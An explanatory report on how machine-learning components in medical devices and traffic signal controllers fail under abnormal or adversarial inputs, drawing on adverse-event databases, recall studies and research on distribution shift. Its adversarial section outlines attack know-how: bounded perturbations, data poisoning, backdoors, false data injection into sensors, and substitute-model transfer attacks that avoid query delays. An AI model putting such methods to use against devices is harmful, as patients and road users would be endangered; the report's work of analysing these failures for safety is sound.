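# How AI decision components in medical devices and road transport fail under adversarial or abnormal inputs

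## What is an AI decision component, and which inputs count as adversarial or abnormal?

An AI decision component is the part of a device that uses a learned model to turn data into a diagnosis, an alarm, a dose, a manoeuvre or a signal change. A learned model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past examples. Older devices follow rules that an engineer wrote down, but a learned model has no such list of rules to inspect. It tends to be accurate when it was fitted to many examples that resemble the case at hand. In other cases, nobody can predict much about its output.

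An abnormal input is one that the component's makers did not build it to handle. It arises from a fault, a change in conditions or a rare event, with no intent to deceive. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or invented to make the component decide wrongly.

This report covers regulated medical devices, automated vehicles and road infrastructure such as traffic signals. It excludes chatbots that answer health questions and the theft of patient data from a model. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, count more than 1,016 devices with learned models that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2024, 76.5% of them for radiological imaging. Some are only software, for a phone or a hospital computer, and others come with hardware. Automated devices do not always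 use machine learning. Mitra and colleagues note that the automated insulin pumps on sale in 2025 did not, although some ran fairly sophisticated predictive control algorithms.

### From sensor to action

A decision starts with a sensor measurement, which a data path (a cable, a radio link, a hospital database or a person typing) carries to the learned model. The model computes a score or a proposed action. A decision rule, usually fixed, limits or blocks the proposal, and a human or an actuator carries out what is left.

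Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested an insulin-dosing adviser in three Chinese hospitals. Their protocol illustrates most of these links. A glucometer measured capillary blood before meals and at bedtime, and the values went automatically into the hospital information system. The algorithm used these values and the patient's insulin regimen to calculate doses for the next 24 hours, which physicians reviewed on the morning round. Among 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, patients on the adviser's doses spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for patients on senior physicians' doses. This result met the trial's criterion for being no worse than the physicians' doses.

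The physicians adopted 752 of the adviser's 760 recommendations. That is reasonable with an adviser this good, but the trial did not test false readings, so the figure cannot show whether a physician would notice a dose based on one. The patients also wore a continuous glucose sensor, which might have exposed a wrong meter reading, but by design nobody used its data for treatment.

At home, the patient is the last person to act on the device's output. d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin app, takes glucose values typed into the phone or sent over the cloud from a linked meter. Innolitics' *d-Nav System*, a page that reproduces the regulator's clearance summary, states that changed dose recommendations can reach the patient without the prescriber's agreement. According to the same page, fixed rules limit most dose changes to 20% and stop the app from adjusting doses past certain thresholds. The app also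 recommends no dose when the glucose reading is low, according to ADCES's *d nav by hygieia*, an entry in a diabetes educators' app directory.

It is unclear whether d-Nav contains a learned model. Mitra and colleagues list it under reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), the Innolitics page describes rule-based logic, and FDA records class it only as a drug-dose calculator. Either way, it illustrates the links around the model well. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a system that certainly has a learned core, with a dosing policy trained on a model of the patient before a first trial in 16 people.

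A traffic-signal controller has the same links. Cameras, radars or lidars (laser scanners) detect the vehicles. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) defines the control policy as what decides which phase (group of traffic movements) to serve at any time. Load switches power the lamps. Montgomery County's cabinet specification (1998) also requires a malfunction management unit. The Texas *Traffic Signals Manual*, published by TxDOT, prescribes flashing red on all sides when a monitor of this type detects a malfunction.

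Few traffic signals use learned policies so far. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes the prevailing practice as actuated control, in which fixed logic extends or ends a green light based on vehicle detection. It also identifies several obstacles to using learned control on real roads. Evidence on learned control therefore comes largely from simulation. In the simulated intersection of *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), green lights last between 15 and 60 seconds, and the learned policy cannot change the 3-second yellow.

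Most of these rules act on the output. False traffic data cannot shorten the yellow light in that design, but it can still cause repeated green lights for an empty road. Likewise, a 20% cap on each dose increase slows an error without removing it. Five consecutive 20% increases multiply a dose by about 2.5, which is presumably one reason for also having the stopping thresholds.

### Cause, failure mode, hazard and harm

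Suppose a damaged test strip makes a meter read high, and the adviser then recommends too much insulin. The damaged strip is the cause. The failure mode is a recurring way in which the component departs from what it should do, in this case recommending too much insulin after a falsely high reading. The hazard is the dangerous state that follows, in which a patient is about to inject the excess. The harm is hypoglycaemia, which may not occur if the patient eats early or a nurse catches the error.

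On the road, the cause might be a stuck detector, and the failure mode a long green light for an approach with no traffic. The hazard is then a queue that backs up into the previous junction, and the harm is a collision there. An investigator who counts only harms misses every failure that by luck caused none. Sorting only by cause puts overdoses of the same kind into separate categories if one is traced to test strips and another to a network intrusion.

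### Abnormal inputs

The terms below overlap, and authors do not use them uniformly. The illustrations are hypothetical.

| Term | What has gone wrong | Dosing adviser | Signal controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The instrument's output no longer follows the quantity it measures | A meter reads 40 mg/dL too high | A detector signals a waiting car on an empty lane |
| Single anomalous input | One input is so irregular that the model cannot handle it reliably | A record arrives with the last dose missing | Snow on the lens turns a camera frame white |
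| Out-of-distribution input | One input lies far from the training data, though it may be perfectly accurate | A patient takes steroids and the training data held no such patient | A street parade fills the junction |
| Covariate shift | The inputs change; the relation of input to outcome stays | A model from older patients serves younger ones | A new housing estate adds morning traffic |
| Concept drift | The relation of input to outcome changes | A new guideline sets a different dose for the same readings | Roadworks downstream mean that the same queue needs a different green |

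The last two rows have exact definitions, in which $X$ stands for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome that the model predicts. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, defines covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, while $P(Y|X)$, the probability of each outcome given the input, stays the same. Concept shift, its name for concept drift, is a change in $P(Y|X)$. The review also defines label shift, in which $P(Y)$, the frequency of each outcome, changes while $P(X|Y)$, the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same.

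These kinds of shift can overlap. Guan and colleagues mention a model that moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. If septic patients look the same in both places, this is pure label shift, and by Bayes' rule each patient's odds of sepsis are multiplied by the ratio of the two base odds, $(0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9) = 2.25$. A patient to whom the model assigns a 30% risk then has an actual risk of about 49%. So $P(Y|X)$ has changed too, although neither the disease nor the medicine has. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) adds that a real shift can alter $P(X)$ and $P(Y|X)$ together, in which case a remedy for only one is not enough.

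For single inputs, Guan and colleagues define an anomaly as a case outside the support of the training distribution, meaning in a region where that distribution assigns zero probability. This definition is hard to apply because nobody has the distribution itself, only a finite sample from it. A device can instead measure how far an input is from the sample, but someone has to choose the distance measure and the cut-off.

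The definition also misses many sensor faults. Ohio DOT's *733 Traffic Signal Controller Material*, a state purchasing specification, requires controllers to log detectors that send constant calls (signals that a vehicle is waiting) and detectors that send none. One call is normal, and so is a minute without any, so these faults show only in the pattern over hours. The steroid patient is the reverse case, because every instrument works but the model still cannot handle the input reliably.

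Guan and colleagues also separate "soft" from "hard" failure. In a soft failure, performance declines gradually as the data drift, and the decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. In a hard failure, a single bad input, such as an extreme laboratory value or an unreadable image, produces a sudden and possibly confident error. They tie soft failure to distribution shift and hard failure to anomalies, which is a fair rule of thumb but has exceptions. A laboratory that replaces its analyser can shift the whole distribution overnight, and they acknowledge in their review that a shift can cause a sharp drop in performance. It seems better to use "hard" and "soft" for how the failure unfolds, and to name the type of input separately.

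### Adversarial inputs

The usual formal definition supposes an attacker who may change the input only slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set it out for images. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the correct answer and $J(\theta, x, y)$ the loss, a number that grows as the model with parameters $\theta$ gets the answer more wrong. The attacker looks for the change $d$ that solves

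$$\max_{d} \; J(\theta, x+d, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |d_i| \le e \;\text{ for every pixel } i.$$

The bound $e$ stands in for "nobody would notice".

A tiny $e$ can be enough because the effects of small changes to many pixels add up. The simplest model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results into a score and converts the score into a probability. Changing the input by $d$ changes the score by $w \cdot d$, where $w$ is the list of weights. The score rises most when every pixel moves by the full $e$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The total increase is then $e \times m \times n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels.

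For example, a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels. If each weight has size 0.01 and each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $0.02 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 2$. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. If the score started at −1, it ends at +1, and the logistic function, the standard conversion from score to probability, gives 73% instead of 27%. This flips the answer, although each pixel contributed only 0.0002 to the change.

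Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because they mostly cancel. With random signs, the score typically moves by $0.0002 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.02$, a hundredth of the worst case, and the probability stays at about 27%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise also did little to protect a network when used in training. One of their networks for handwritten digits misread 89.4% of adversarial images. Training the same kind of network on adversarial images cut that to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise.

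They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on this. It traced the exact linear pieces of trained networks and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random one. So although the arithmetic above is exact for a linear model, it may not explain why the attack also works on deep networks.

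The formula also fits a dosing adviser badly because the adviser has few inputs. With 20 inputs instead of 10,000, the same weights and the same $e$ would move the score by 0.004. Real weights would be larger, but the attacker still could not spread the change thinly over thousands of numbers. A false glucose reading goes unnoticed because it is plausible. A reading of 250 mg/dL would not seem unusual in a person with diabetes, even if the true value was 130. "Adversarial input" therefore has to include fabricated readings as well as the small, bounded changes that the formula describes.

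### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks first by when they occur. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model during use. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the model learns incorrectly and may fail even on unaltered inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts at both stages, planting a pattern in the training data and later presenting the same pattern to the model in use.

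Attackers often target connected devices during use through false data injection, which means feeding them invented or altered readings through the sensors, the network or connected equipment. Mitra and colleagues consider it the easiest attack to carry out and the hardest to detect, partly because the attacker can compromise the meter or camera that supplies the data and leave the device itself alone. False readings injected during use can also corrupt later training if the device updates its model from its own records.

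Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole design, including the weights. The worst-case calculation above needs those weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls between the two. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

How long it takes to make 1,000 queries depends on the device. A program can send that many images to an online classifier very quickly. A traffic signal that holds each green for at least 15 seconds would take more than four hours to make 1,000 choices, and a ward system that recommends one set of doses a day would take nearly three years. These delays offer some protection, but an attacker can avoid them by training a substitute model, developing the attack on it, and then using that attack on the target.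 Such transfers often succeed because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between their answers.

White-box studies are mostly used to find out how bad the worst case is, and they are a poor guide to what criminals do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation.

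### The same input by accident or by design

A learned model receives numbers with no record of what produced them. If a traffic signal controller gets a constant vehicle call from an empty lane, it responds the same way whether water has got into the detector or someone is transmitting a false signal. The failure mode is the same in both cases, and much of the defence can be the same too.

Adversarial and abnormal inputs are also linked mathematically. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that adversarial examples exist because models make some errors on corrupted images. In the linear example, random noise with a typical size of 0.43 per pixel, enough to ruin most pictures, would push the model over the 50% line about once in a hundred images. A chosen change of just over 0.01 per pixel does it every time. Both cross the same boundary, but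 the attacker takes the shortest path to it.

Testing has to treat abnormal and adversarial inputs differently. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) describes robustness to corruption as average-case performance and robustness to attack as worst-case performance. A maker can estimate average-case performance by running the device on a large sample of faulty inputs and counting the errors. That error rate doesn't predict performance against an attacker, who can pick the one input in a million that fails.

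An attacker can also repeat the input. Accidental faults in separate devices are often independent, so a second meter helps guard against a faulty one. But an attacker who controls the data path behind both meters can make them show the same false value, and can do this at a chosen time in every device of that model they can reach.

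## What do malfunction, injury and recall reports show about AI medical devices?

In the United States, most public evidence on how medical devices fail once they are on sale comes from the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE), the FDA's database of adverse event reports. An adverse event report is a notice to the FDA that a device has malfunctioned or may have caused harm. Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes must file these reports, and anyone else, including clinicians and patients, may file them.

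According to the FDA's search page for the database, a manufacturer must report when it learns of information that reasonably suggests one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, explain that a malfunction here means a failure to perform as intended, and that bad design, poor labelling and user error can all be factors in a reportable event. The deadline is usually 30 days, but five if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

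An event must be reported if a device "may have caused" it, so a report records only a suspicion. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* explains that these reports alone cannot show how often an event happens or what caused it, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the FDA does not know how often people use each device. Fifty reports would be alarming for a device that has made 1,000 measurements but might not be for one that has made ten million, and MAUDE contains only the reports, not the number of measurements.

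The FDA planned to move the reports into a new platform, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System, by the end of May 2026, and promised real-time publication and easier searching. These changes should help researchers find reports, but the reports will still lack any facts that the person filing them left out.

### The early reports and the 82% figure

Between January 2015 and October 2021, MAUDE received 266 reports that researchers could match to devices with confirmed machine learning, and these involved only 25 devices. In 2023, the researchers attributed 218 of the reports (82%) to problems with data input and 25 to algorithm errors, in which the device produced a wrong result from its data.

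The 82% is weaker evidence than it seems that AI devices mostly fail because they receive bad data. One model of mammography machine supplied 184 of the 266 reports, and the researchers classified its reports under data input. Without that machine, data input accounts for 34 of the remaining 82 reports, or about 41%, and the share of algorithm errors rises from 9% to about 30%. (One of the machine's reports describes wrongly entered data and may belong under user error, which would raise the 41% by a point or two.)

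"Data input" is also a broad label. In 203 of the 218 reports, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical problems such as broken parts, overheating, scans that stopped midway, or an X-ray arm that moved without a command. These faults are dangerous, and the arm struck three patients, but the learned model received no data to process. Only 15 reports describe faulty data reaching the device, including images with artefacts or with a known lesion barely visible. Abnormal input that could mislead a model therefore accounts for about 6% of the 266 reports.

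The algorithm errors are also hard to attribute to a learned model. In one case, software that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan gave values of 0.83 and 0.92, which indicated no significant problem, for a patient who had just had a heart attack. A second analysis gave a value below 0.50 and one of 0.74, and the patient needed an emergency procedure. According to the manufacturer, the learned part of the product extracts the shape of the arteries and a physics model then calculates the flow, but it is unclear from the report which of the two went wrong.

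Only 18 of the 266 reports (7%) described problems with how people used the devices, but 10 of those 18 involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems (13%). Harm was therefore 4.2 times as common in reports of use problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). This finding does not depend on the mammography machine, since 14% of that machine's reports describe harm, close to the 13% for all device problems.

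The reporting rules may explain part of the ratio, though. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but it may never learn of a user's harmless mistake. If harmless mistakes are missing from the database, user mistakes will look more dangerous than they are.

The individual cases are more informative than the ratio. Five people received a reading of "normal sinus rhythm" from a consumer ECG device while having a heart attack, and at least one of them delayed seeking care. The device checks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect a heart attack, which can occur with a normal rhythm, so the learned model may have been right about the rhythm all five times. In another case, a radiotherapy planner working from home on a small laptop screen seems to have moved the treatment target with an accidental click. The later review missed the error, and the patient's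 first treatment went to the wrong place.

### A larger sample with different devices

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices that the FDA authorised in the same period. Most concern two products. bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes by mass spectrometry accounts for 319 reports, mostly of misidentified organisms, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor accounts for 275, mainly of incorrect readings.

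Fewer than five devices reportedly account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure conflicts with the same source's breakdown by product code (the FDA's label for a type of device). The four largest codes hold 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, and four devices cannot account for more than that. The reports are highly concentrated either way, since the two leading products account for 63%.

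A different product dominated the earlier sample, partly because the FDA did not record in a searchable way which devices use machine learning, so researchers had to work from lists. The study of 266 reports excluded blood glucose meters because their approval documents showed no sign of machine learning. Babic and colleagues relied on the FDA's list of AI devices, and a glucose meter accounts for 29% of their reports. Because adding or removing one product changes the results this much, it seems unwise to draw conclusions about AI devices in general from either sample.

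A product with many reports isn't necessarily bad. Babic and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may appear often because it reports diligently, and that many of the glucose monitor's reports trace back to users, including one who had used an expired cartridge of test strips. Conversely, a heart-rate monitoring platform called WAVE has only two reports in the sample, but in both it failed to send emergency alerts to the people who should have received them.

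All 943 reports also omit the location of the event, 32% omit its date, and 30% omit the reporter's occupation. The missing locations are mostly a general weakness of MAUDE, since 90% of reports on all devices lack them. But location matters more for a learned model, which may work well in one hospital and badly in another. Without it, nobody can use the reports to check whether errors cluster at particular sites.

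The event categories are unreliable as well. The sample contains two reports filed as deaths, both about the glucose monitor. In one, a user's wife told the company that her husband had died, but the death was later found to be unrelated to the device. In the other, a husband reported his wife's death, but nothing in the report indicated that the device was involved. Conversely, one of the 266 earlier reports is filed as "other" even though an anonymous reporter blamed aggressive insulin-dosing software for "several unfortunate outcomes", including a death. The manufacturer could not confirm the events.

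Another report, filed as an injury, concerned a patient whose coronary blood-flow analysis by HeartFlow was negative in January 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been a false negative. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to an analyst's mistake, not a software fault. That may well be correct, but the company was investigating its own product, and Babic and colleagues note that reporting receives very little oversight.

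### Which devices do manufacturers recall?

A recall is firmer evidence than an adverse event report, because a manufacturer or the FDA has decided that a product needs correcting or removing. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for features associated with recall among 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of these within 458 days of authorisation. The researchers combined MAUDE reports with manufacturers' announcements of corrective actions (field safety notices) from 18 European countries.

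Their model gives the probability that a device has been recalled by time $t$ as

$$F(t) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{t}{\lambda_0}\right)^{\alpha} e^{\eta}\right),$$

where $\lambda_0$ and $\alpha$ set how quickly recalls arrive and whether they speed up or slow down with age, and $\eta$ adds up the effects of the device's features. Each feature has a hazard ratio, the number by which it multiplies the rate of recall at any moment. A ratio of 1 means no association. Because the model had more than 30 candidate features and only 43 recalls to learn from, Ren and colleagues used a prior (a starting assumption) that pulls weak associations towards 1.

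| Feature | Recalled devices with it | Recalled devices without it | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 29 of 239 | 14 of 664 | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| A reported usage problem | 12 of 31 | 31 of 872 | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| A report with insufficient information | 9 of 18 | 34 of 885 | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| No information on whether a clinical study exists | 13 of 180 | 13 of 505 (study reported) | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

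A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio, if the model and its prior are right. Ren and colleagues estimate that a typical radiology device with a clinical study and no reported problems has a 3.7% chance of recall within a year. If that baseline were exact, a usage problem would raise the chance to about 12%. The data are also compatible with the values at the ends of the interval, which are 3.6%, or essentially no increase, and 33%, or about nine times the baseline.

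The baseline is also uncertain, which widens the range further. For a device with no clinical study and a usage problem in the European notices, the estimated chance of recall within a year is 49%, with an interval from 10% to 98%. That interval is too wide to be much help to a hospital in predicting whether such a device will be recalled.

Ren and colleagues count an association as evidence of increased risk if the ratio has at least an 80% probability of being above 1. This low threshold leaves up to a 20% chance that a feature has no such effect, and they applied it to many features at once. The link with usage problems comes close to the more common 95% standard, but the link with missing clinical information, which they emphasise in their conclusions, is much weaker.

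The study also does not describe a check that usage problems were reported before the recall. It counted a device as having a usage problem if anyone had reported one by the end of August 2024. Some manufacturers may have issued a European safety notice about the same fault that led to the American recall. In that case the notice could not have predicted the recall, and part of the association would come from counting the same event twice.

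The association with hardware is the strongest in the study, and its interval lies entirely above 1. It is probably weak evidence about learned models, because a device with a scanner or a pump attached can overheat, jam or break, as well as fail in every way that software can. The mammography machine in the earlier sample is an example. Ren and colleagues report no clear link between problems with the software itself and recall after adjustment, although manufacturers had recalled 11 of the 38 devices with such a problem.

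### Why another study counted 182 recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found more recalls, with 182 recall events across 60 of 950 devices (6.3%), an average of three per recalled device. Most of the difference between 43 and 182 comes from what the studies counted. This paper counted each pairing of an FDA recall number with a device as one event, so a fault that affects four of a company's devices under one recall number counts four times, and a device with three recall numbers counts three times.

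The difference between 43 and 60 recalled devices is harder to explain. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports the 43, from a list that ended in August 2024. Lee and colleagues searched a slightly longer list in late November. About 3.4% of the devices in their study were recalled in their first year. Even if that rate applied to all 950 devices, three more months would add only about eight recalled devices, so the two groups probably also differed in how they matched recalls to devices.

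Lee and colleagues used the causes manufacturers gave to attribute 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. These problems look very different from the mechanical failures that dominate the early MAUDE reports. But "measurement error" includes both miscalibrated sensors and wrong model outputs, so we can't tell from these categories how many of the 109 events involved machine learning.

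They also found that 43% of the recall events came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the figure for all devices cleared through the same route. That is a share of recalls, not the risk that a device will be recalled. About 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

The two studies agree more closely on clinical evidence than their main estimates suggest. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In Ren and colleagues' data, the raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one, a ratio of 3. The gap shrinks in their model, which adjusts for more features and pulls weak associations towards 1. Untested devices may fail more often, but they may also differ in other ways, such as the hardware they contain, and neither study can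 separate these explanations.

### The TruDi sinus-surgery reports

The best-known case of alleged harm concerns TruDi, a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 Reuters investigation, compared reports to the FDA from before and after the change. In TruDi's roughly three years on the market without machine learning, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

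According to these unconfirmed reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them, partly because a court order protects the supporting documents. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and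 any alleged injury. It added that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the events happened.

The jump from 8 reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show whether TruDi became less safe. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* warns against using report numbers alone to evaluate a change in event rates over time. Reuters does not give the number of operations that used TruDi in each period. If use grew tenfold, reports would have grown about as much even with no change in safety. One incident can also produce several reports, and publicity or a lawsuit can encourage people to file them. The two strokes are not independent evidence either, since the same surgeon performed both operations.

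Acclarent described the learned component as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The alleged failures mostly concern the displayed position of the instruments, and it is unclear whether the learned component helps calculate that position. If it does not, a navigation error could have the same cause as errors before 2021. To find out, an investigator would need the system's logs and scans, and a test of the same operation on a model head with the machine learning switched on and off.

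Manufacturers sometimes have records that let them investigate a report. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or data display problems, but declined to explain each incident fully. Across all AI devices, Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming.

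### Failures that leave no report

People can only report failures they notice, and some of the failures that matter most for learned models are hard to notice in a single patient. If a device estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the estimate may not be wrong, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives the same 80% estimate to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease. The device is clearly wrong about the group, but no individual result proves it, and MAUDE accepts reports about individual events.

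Reports also miss gradual drift. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 8% over two years as the patients change, each extra error looks like the errors doctors already expect. Babic and colleagues point out that such a shift is not a reportable event, and they propose that manufacturers submit quarterly updates on changes to a device's training data and conditions of use. The recall counts also exclude software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls, so they would miss a company that finds drift and quietly retrains its model.

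A missed diagnosis is discovered only if something else reveals it, as a further scan did for the HeartFlow patient, who had chest pain. If a scan reader misses a small tumour and the patient has no further test until symptoms appear years later, the doctor may never connect the late diagnosis with the earlier result. False alarms are easier to spot because a follow-up test usually exposes them. But doctors may simply ignore a poor tool, and Babic and colleagues note that nobody then has much reason to file a report.

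Neither these studies nor the Reuters investigation describes a report that attributes an event to an attack. This is some evidence that attacks on AI devices are not a common and obvious cause of harm, but only weak evidence that they do not occur. An injected glucose reading can look plausible, so a resulting recall would most likely count as a measurement error in Lee and colleagues' scheme. To recognise an attack, the manufacturer would have to compare the reading with the device's logs and the original sensor data. In one of the DarioHealth reports, the user refused to troubleshoot with the company, which concluded that it did not have enough information to investigate.

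## Why do medical models fail when patients, sensors or records change?

A slow rise in a model's error rate seldom leads to an adverse event report, so most evidence of it comes from studies that compare the model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. These studies usually measure discrimination and calibration.

A model can lose either discrimination or calibration while keeping the other. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random patient who develops the condition gets a higher score than a random patient who does not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every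 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop the condition.

### A new analyser or scanner

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from the level of lactate in the blood, which tends to rise in severe illness. It computes

$$\text{log-odds} = -2 + 0.5 \times \text{lactate}$$

and sounds an alarm when the risk reaches 50%, which happens at a lactate of 4.0. The hospital then buys an analyser that reads 0.6 too low. A patient whose true lactate is 4.4 should have log-odds of 0.2 and a risk of 55%. The analyser reports 3.8, so the model computes log-odds of −0.1 and a risk of 47.5%, and no alarm sounds.

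A lactate of 3.8 is an ordinary value, so a check for impossible readings would not catch the fault. The alarm now goes off at a true lactate of 4.6 instead of 4.0, and misses every patient in between. The fault would not show up in the AUC if all samples went through the new analyser, because every score would fall by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. If only half the wards used it, the ranking would change, because a patient with a true lactate of 4.4 measured on the new analyser would score below a patient at 4.0 measured on the old one.

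The laboratory can find this error by running the same blood samples through both machines, and fix it by adding 0.6. A new scanner is harder to correct for because it can change the contrast, sharpness and noise of a whole image at once. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, lists new scanners and changed imaging protocols as causes of declining performance, and advises finding the precise cause before changing the model.

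### New patients

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every prediction of four models in use at hospitals in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. One of these, BEACON, warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Its AUC for respiratory failure was 0.97 in patients under 50 but 0.82 in those aged 65 or over. A unit with older patients should therefore expect a lower AUC than Bern's, even if its equipment and staff work in the same way.

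The largest of the four deployments was a model in New York that made 2.9 million predictions of missed appointments. It is not a medical device, but it clearly shows the effect of unfamiliar cases. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the total, and 42% of them were for women's health, compared with 6% at other times. The model predicted that patients would miss 32% of these evening appointments, but they missed 59%. Its AUC was only 0.646 on ordinary days, and it fell by up to 0.084 during storms, floods and heat waves, when patients had new reasons to stay at home.

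A patient can come to differ from a model's training data even during one hospital stay. In Vietnam, a model that predicts worsening tetanus from a wearable pulse sensor kept raising alerts while patients were recovering. Noori and colleagues suggest that its training data contained few recordings from recovery, when treatments such as magnesium alter the pulse waveform. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only 15 patients.

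### Changed practice and coding

Hospital records depend on what staff do as well as on how ill the patients are. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only when they are worried, and a model learns to treat the order as a warning sign. Under a new protocol, nurses then test every patient with a fever. The order now carries much less information, but the model gives it the same weight and raises too many alarms. If the hospital also changes how it codes sepsis, the model's inputs and the recorded outcome change together, which *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) describes as common.

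Better treatment can also make a model wrong. If a new drug halves deaths at every level of severity, an old mortality model will still rank patients correctly but predict about twice as many deaths as occur. Guan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury. The models' discrimination remained stable, but calibration worsened as the frequency of kidney injury and its relation to the predictors changed.

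### Missing and out-of-date data

BEACON's most dangerous failure in Bern involved accurate but old measurements. For patients who went into circulatory failure within eight hours of a prediction, Noori and colleagues found that the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

This is probably because doctors often test patients they are worried about, so a long gap between tests usually means a patient is stable. The model learned this association, which is wrong for a patient whose decline nobody has noticed. A doctor might also take the falling score as a sign of recovery.

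BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem and found only a minor effect in tests on stored data. But those tests excluded periods when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when old results matter most.

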